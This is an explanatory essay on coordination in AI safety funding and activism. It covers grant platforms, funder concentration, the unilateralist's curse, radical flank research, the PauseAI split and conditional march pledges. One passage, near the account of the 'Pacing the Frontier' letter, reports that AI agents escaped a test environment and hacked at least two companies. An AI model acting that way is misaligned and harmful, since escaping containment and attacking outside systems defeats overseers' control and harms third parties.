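A public list of projects is simpler than an algorithm and open to donors of any size. The website grantmaking.ai aims to list every AI safety funding opportunity and let anyone in the field contribute evaluations. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* announced that the site was offering $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

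Applicants to Lightcone Commons reveal less to the public. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains that funders and evaluators can see an application by default and may share it, while each funder decides whether to publish its grants. In private, reviewers may be more willing to mention a founder's bad record, and applicants may be more open about failed work. But if a funder keeps a rejection private, the next funder may have to repeat the whole investigation.

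A database can prevent accidental duplication if people keep it up to date, but it doesn't remove donors' incentive to wait for someone else to fund a project. Showing that another donor is about to fund it may even encourage people to hold back, which is why GiveWell avoided frequent updates. The most useful design would probably publish needs and evaluations early but reveal donors' commitments together, once they were binding. Funding systems can also share information. Lightcone Commons, for example, has imported applications from grantmaking.ai so that applicants don't have to write everything twice.

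### What no rule can do

Better software can't remove every incentive to lie. Ideally, a rule for spending several donors' money would have three properties:

- It is efficient, meaning that no other way of spending the money would please one donor more without pleasing another less.
- It is fair, at least in the weak sense that some money goes to a project each donor supports.
- It is proof against misreporting, so that no donor can get a better result by lying about which projects they support.

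Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and colleagues proved in 2021 that no rule can always have all three. Their result holds even when donors simply divide projects into those they support and those they don't, and care only how much money goes to the ones they support.

A rule can have any two of these properties. Giving everything to the project with the most supporters is efficient and gives donors no reason to lie, but the projects that minority donors support may get nothing, so those donors would do better not to take part. Another rule adds up the money going to the projects each donor supports, then chooses the allocation that maximises the product of these totals. This is efficient and fair, but a donor can sometimes gain by lying.

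A third rule spends each donor's money on whichever of their supported projects has the most supporters overall. It is fair and leaves no reason to lie, but it can waste money. Seven donors with $1 million each show how:

| Donors | Projects they support |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and D |
| 1 | B and D |
| 2 | A and C |
| 2 | B and C |
| 1 | Only C |

C has five supporters, A and B have three each, and D has two, so the rule gives $5 million to C and $1 million each to A and B. Moving A's money to C and B's money to D would leave the first six donors as satisfied as before and send another $1 million to the only project the seventh supports.

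The theorem also applies to more detailed systems such as the S-Process, because a recommender can express simple support by drawing the same flat curve for every project they like and zero for the rest. Designers must therefore choose which property to weaken. Leaving some room for dishonesty is reasonable among a few people who know one another, but it would be riskier if hundreds of new donors joined, as the people running the platforms hope.

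### One large funder or many small ones

A field with a single funder would have no giver's dilemma, and AI safety has been fairly close to that. According to the AI safety funder bulletin's rough figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 73% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. If it gives $1 billion in 2026, its share will fall to about 56%.

A dominant funder can see most of the field's applications, notice when two groups propose the same work, and pay for a missing piece without asking anyone. It can also employ specialists a small foundation couldn't afford.

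Its mistakes, however, affect everyone. Say a funder accepts 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. If it is the only funder, one good project in five gets nothing. With three independent funders of the same quality, each able to pay for a project alone, the chance that all three reject a good one is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

If three funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of accepting a bad project, the chance that at least one accepts it is 27%. Having many funders is better when good projects are rare and failures cost only money.

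Funders that keep their money separate may still not make independent judgements. Moskovitz provides much of Coefficient Giving's money and also appears on the first list of Lightcone Commons' funders. Caleb Parikh, one of the platform's evaluators, runs two of the other funds on that list. Zvi worries that large organisations which pass on other people's money tend to make correlated mistakes. Small funders could too if they read the same evaluations and trust the same few people.

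Grantees that depend on one funder are also vulnerable when its priorities change, as ALLFED was when the Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its support. If an organisation's only funder has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the organisation has a 10% chance each year of losing all its funding. With four equal and independent funders, that chance falls to 0.01%, although there is a 34% chance that at least one of them leaves. The organisation also has to write four sets of applications and reports.

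Dependence on one donor can also affect what grantees say. A group that advises governments on AI may seem less credible if nearly all its money comes from one donor with known views. Longview Philanthropy's fund for smaller donors considers whether a project would benefit from diverse funding, because support from its 2,000 or more contributors can help a group show that it is independent of major funders and the AI industry.

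Small funders who want to correct a large one's mistakes face a selection problem. Zvi notes that the obvious opportunities probably already have money, so those that remain include many that others have examined and rejected. Suppose 40% of projects are good, and a large funder with the accuracy described above has already made its choices. Among the projects it rejected, the share of good ones is

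(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 13%.

A small funder that picks at random from the projects a large funder has rejected will usually waste its money. If it first makes an independent assessment of the same quality as the large funder's, 54% of the projects it selects will be good. If it applies that assessment to projects the large funder has never seen, the share is 84%. A small funder that knows a capable researcher who has never applied for a grant can therefore add more than one that reviews the large funder's rejections.

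## Choosing tactics when one organisation's actions affect the rest

An organisation that has money and knows which risk to work on must still choose a tactic. It can do technical research, advise governments, campaign in public, work inside companies or train people for any of these. Its choice affects other organisations. If a campaigner smashes a window, a policy institute working on the same risk may lose its next meeting with a minister. If one laboratory publishes a dangerous discovery, the discovery becomes public even if every other laboratory that made it kept quiet.

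### The steps behind each tactic

All five tactics depend on what other people do. A march, for example, works only if it changes what somebody in power does. The table lists the steps each tactic needs. The weak steps it identifies are rough judgements and will vary between risks and countries.

| Tactic | Steps it needs | Step that often fails | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | A method works, developers can afford it, and they use it | Use by developers | Company safety teams, or governments that require it |
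| Advice to governments | Officials hear the advice, ministers adopt it, and agencies enforce it | Adoption, if voters don't care | Campaign groups |
| Public campaigning | People notice the danger, demand action, and get a measure that works | Turning concern into a workable measure | Policy institutes |
| Work inside companies | Staff spot a danger, managers listen, and rivals don't take over the risky work | Restraint by rivals | Governments, or agreements between companies |
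| Training people | Trainees learn useful skills, find jobs, and do better than whoever would have had those jobs | Finding jobs | Funders and new organisations |

A funder can look for the weakest step by putting a rough probability on each one, assuming that the earlier steps succeed. Suppose a new method for controlling AI has a 30% chance of working, a 50% chance of being cheap enough, and a 20% chance that companies then adopt it. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

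0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3%.

Adding ten percentage points to the chance of adoption would raise this to 4.5%, while adding ten to the chance that the method works would raise it only to 4%. As with layers of defence, the money and effort needed to improve a step also matter. If companies will adopt the method only when a law forces them to, the research group should probably work with a policy institute, which has a comparative advantage in lobbying, instead of lobbying alone.

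Campaigners disagree about which step in their own plans is weakest. PauseAI aims to build enough public support worldwide to create the political will for an international pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) has a similar goal, with one team to alert the public and another to help policymakers respond. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI reasoned that public demand makes regulation more likely because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

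The November 2025 paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete* finds little strong evidence that experts' warnings since the launch of ChatGPT have made the public more interested in regulating AI. It argues that talking to people directly about existential risk may be the wrong approach. If so, more warnings of the same kind would do little, even if politicians respond to public opinion.

PauseAI UK has worked on the later steps. Before a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, it sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. The debate could not change the law, but it put the group in touch with MPs who might propose amendments to a cyber security bill.

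One funder can also pay for several steps at once. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, which it announced in *Open Thread 428*, covered protective equipment, policy work and efforts to bring more people into the field.

### The unilateralist's curse

When many people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits into the wild, but it took only one, a grazier called Thomas Austin, to start a plague in 1859.

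Suppose 15 people can each take a harmful step. All of them want to do good, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%.

The chance would be 23% with five people and 92% with 50, even if none of them were selfish or unusually careless. The same arithmetic gave a 27% chance that at least one of three independent funders would back a bad project.

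The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block a good step. If 15 countries must all ratify a treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty has a 54% chance of failing.

The curse could do great harm when it involves dangerous biological information. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but might also help somebody make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one of them mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread. If the scientists worked in 15 separate laboratories, the danger would be harder to see, because each laboratory might consider only its own 5% chance of making a mistake.

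Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to counter the unilateralist's curse. Under this principle, anyone who wants to serve the common good and could act alone should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias.

The obvious way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning first. That is awkward with dangerous biology, because every laboratory that hears about the discovery could leak it.

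A scientist who can't consult anyone can still allow for the curse. Their decision to publish matters only if everyone else has decided against it, and in that case they are probably the most optimistic person in the group. They should therefore demand stronger evidence than if they were the only person able to publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger in a model where the true value of publishing and each person's error both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can publish, they should do so if they estimate the value above 0. If two people can, each should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

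People can also agree to follow a common rule whatever they privately believe. Even an arbitrary rule helps: if only the tallest of the 15 may decide, the chance of the harmful step falls from 54% to 5%. With a majority vote, it falls to about 1 in 5 million if their errors are independent.

Scientists have adopted rules of this kind before. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. In the early 2000s, after two studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse. Screening would not stop a determined scientist from posting a paper online, but it gives other scientists a clear norm to follow.

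A review helps less if the reviewers share the researchers' outlook. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, criticises scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When challenged, they tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities.

### When caution blocks a good idea

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. Bostrom and colleagues raise the leak as an objection to their own principle, and admit that following the principle throughout history might not have made the world better.

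*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that people who dissent already risk losing friends, funding and promotion. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they should. If so, following a principle of conforming more would make them too cautious.

Majority voting can work much worse than independent decisions when most people are wrong. Suppose publishing a finding would do good by helping vaccine developers, but each of 15 laboratories has only a 30% chance of realising this. The chance that the finding is published is 99.5% if each laboratory decides for itself, but only 5% if they decide by majority vote.

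Shared errors also make a vote less reliable. If ten of the 15 laboratories rely on the same adviser, that adviser in effect has ten votes. The chance that the group approves a harmful step then rises from 1 in 5 million to at least the adviser's chance of being wrong, perhaps 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest letting outsiders vote, which might have favoured Ellsberg. Another answer is that their model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Officials who had helped run the war had their own reasons to keep the papers secret, so their silence was weak evidence that secrecy was right.

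Armstrong argues that extra caution about the curse matters most where society has no safeguards to catch mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problems. Such safeguards are often missing for rare but extreme disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Engineered pathogens can involve all three.

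It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. A laboratory that wrongly keeps quiet this year can usually publish next year, but it can't withdraw instructions that other people have copied. Sharing an unpopular argument about which risk is largest is much safer, because others can answer it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay recommends, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." That is good advice for work on dangerous biology, where people need to question the group's view but should rarely override it alone.

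### Radical groups and moderate allies

Some tactics affect allies mainly by changing the allies' reputations. Suppose a protest benefits the group that stages it by 3 units but harms each of ten allies by 0.5. The group would consider the protest a success, although the field as a whole is 2 units worse off. If the protest instead makes each ally look more reasonable, a benefit of 0.5 each, the field gains 8 units.

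Social scientists call this influence on moderate groups the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a group that used either moderate or radical tactics. The moderate groups held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The radical animal rights group blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and the radical climate group damaged property and threw stones at fossil fuel employees' cars. All participants in each experiment then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

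| What participants felt about the second group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for animal rights group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for climate group (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for climate group (100-point scale) | 48.88 | 53.13 |

In both experiments, support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by much more. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell by 0.95 points, four times as much as the moderate group gained.

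Simpson and colleagues think the moderate group gained because it looked less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics produced this contrast, but radical demands alone had no consistent effect. Support for the wider cause did not measurably fall.

Participants in the experiments read about the two groups one after the other, which made them easier to contrast. In real life, people may hear about a violent protest and a peaceful group months apart, and remember only that both campaign on the same subject. The experiments also paired the moderate group with either a radical group or another moderate one, so they can't show whether a moderate group does better alongside a radical group than on its own.

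The research group Social Change Lab studied a week-long campaign in November 2022, when the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Pollsters questioned the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study later appeared in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

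That rise of 2.6 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the protests. The study had no comparison group, and a UN climate conference was in the news at the same time. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Even if greater awareness caused all of that extra support, it would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third.

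Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly less support for climate policies, though the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. There were also signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked moderate climate groups becoming less supportive of the policies.

Other research suggests that extreme protests mainly damage the activists' own reputation. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Extreme protests made people think less of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement or to climate action. This is only mildly reassuring, because a study usually needs about 800 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations reliably, and both experiments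 were smaller than that.

Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a more realistic test, in which British adults read real news articles about disruptive protests. The researchers chose 100 articles at random from two years of coverage, giving more weight to those with more readers. Using many articles avoids judging disruptive protest by one unusually popular or unpopular event.

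Together, the studies suggest that radical tactics are unlikely to cause a strong backlash against moderate climate groups, at least in Britain. They don't show that these tactics reduce climate risk, and a small rise in a moderate group's popularity would not justify throwing stones at people.

### Spillovers in AI safety

The results may not carry over to AI safety. In Social Change Lab's second survey, 92% of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, so many of them could probably tell it apart from Friends of the Earth. AI campaign groups are newer and have similar names. Social Change Lab thinks the positive effect may be strongest in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is clear.

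The dispute between PauseAI and Stop AI shows how hard it can be for organisations to keep their reputations separate. Stop AI's founders had belonged to PauseAI but wanted to commit civil disobedience. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), PauseAI US's leader, Elmore, recalls, "I kicked them out." Callers later told police that one founder had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that both groups condemned violence. But both still faced questions from the press after an attack about five months later at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

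Even one protester can create this problem. *Open Thread 428* describes a Pause AI protest outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and X, where somebody tried to start a chant of "You will not replace us!", a slogan American white nationalists have used. The other marchers shushed them. If the chant had caught on, it could have become the only thing anyone remembered about the protest.

PauseAI used to describe PauseAI US as a national organisation within its network. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten, whose author openly takes PauseAI Global's side, reported that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had "split acrimoniously". Their public aims remain close. PauseAI Global (2026) wants a pause until binding international safety standards exist. PauseAI US wants a global treaty and federal and state safeguards, and relies on local groups to press lawmakers.

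Separation lets each organisation make its own decisions, and it should limit the damage if one makes a mistake. But Americans who want to help must now choose between the two organisations or join a smaller group. Outsiders may not notice the split because their names are so similar. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, moderate groups benefited from a contrast in tactics, so two groups with similar tactics probably won't get the same benefit.

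Opponents can also link organisations through their funding. According to Forbes India, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz often use their AI safety grants to try to influence AI companies through research, policy advocacy and lobbying. The couple also held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Coefficient Giving, their main channel for grants, supplies so much of the field's money that an opponent can portray a laboratory, a think tank and a protest group as parts of one campaign, even if they disagree with one another. Attacks on effective altruism as a whole, such as Shultz's article on Anthropic's share sale, also group organisations together in this way.

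Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents persuade people that radicals and moderates are really one group, any benefit to the moderates could shrink or turn into harm. Groups can make this claim less convincing by publishing their funding and finding other donors. They can also criticise one another openly when they disagree, although a bitter quarrel can put off supporters of both.

Moderates within the industry have become bolder. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

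This could be a positive flank effect, since PauseAI had spent years demanding an actual pause, which makes a request for the ability to slow down look mild. But a simpler explanation is that the signatories were reacting to recent events. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman then said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. The letter shows that many insiders will publicly support a moderate request, but it isn't evidence that the protests persuaded them.

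### Acting only if enough others do

A large march can show politicians that many voters care, while a small one can make a cause look unpopular. A conditional commitment reduces the risk of a small turnout by asking people to act only if enough others will. MIRI is collecting pledges for a march in Washington DC to demand a treaty banning the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning machines substantially smarter than any human. The march will take place only if 100,000 people sign up. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, according to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

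People who pledge give up almost nothing if the march never happens, and the number of pledges gives the organisers some idea of demand before they spend much money. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, written when there were 711 pledges, the page's designer hoped to pass 1,000 because more people might then believe the march could happen.

A pledge to march only if 100,000 people sign can still stall. Suppose 1,000 people will sign unprompted, 5,000 more will sign once they see 1,000 names, and another 94,000 will sign once they see 10,000. The count stops at 6,000, although 100,000 people are willing to march together. People may not bother to sign something that looks hopeless, even though they wouldn't have to march unless the total reached 100,000.

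Pledging is also easier than turning up. The organisers aim to give at least a month's notice except in an emergency, and one commenter said this would make fewer than half of all days feasible. If 60% of people kept their pledge, 100,000 pledges would produce 60,000 marchers, and the organisers would need about 167,000 pledges to reach 100,000.

Some commenters suggested starting with a march of 10,000 in San Francisco. One cited the Moscow protests of 2011, where a first rally of 50,000–100,000 people led to a second of 100,000–200,000. The designer replied that even the first rally was far larger than 10,000. He expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, and he did not want to ask famous supporters for help twice. His reply makes sense if the organisers can find a large new audience. If they mostly have to rely on existing supporters, a smaller march would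 give them practice and test whether people turn up.

The page also states that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Some readers who want to stop its development were reluctant to pledge because they don't believe this. The designer thought a march this large would need a broader message, and had once suggested "Build an Off Switch". In February 2026, another commenter noticed that PauseAI did not seem to be involved, although it had more experience of organising protests. A joint march could draw on that experience, but PauseAI's split has since made it harder to know whom to ask.

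Conditional pledges work best when people want to act as long as others do. AI companies have a harder problem, which Axios compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Like the two funders with different favourite causes, they may all prefer an agreement to none, yet each can gain by breaking it, so they need a way to detect and punish cheating. Suppose a company would gain 1 by racing ahead while its rivals slowed down, and the penalty if caught were 2. If inspectors had a 60% chance of catching it, the expected penalty would be 1.2, more than the gain. If they had only a 40% chance, the expected penalty would be 0.8 and the agreement would probably fail.

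Inspectors and penalties take time to arrange. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi supports the employees' letter partly because waiting until a slowdown is urgent might leave companies with no way to coordinate, or only much worse ways. By September, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk had all agreed to "pace the frontier", according to Astral Codex Ten.

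Employees may be the first to notice if a company breaks such a promise. Pamela Mishkin has organised the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to unite workers who want to hold their chief executives to it, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to organise a labour union focused on safety. An engineer who objects alone may lose their job without changing anything, so a conditional pledge could help too. For example, 200 engineers at each company could promise to object publicly if their employer breaks the agreement, and nobody would have to act until all 200 had signed.
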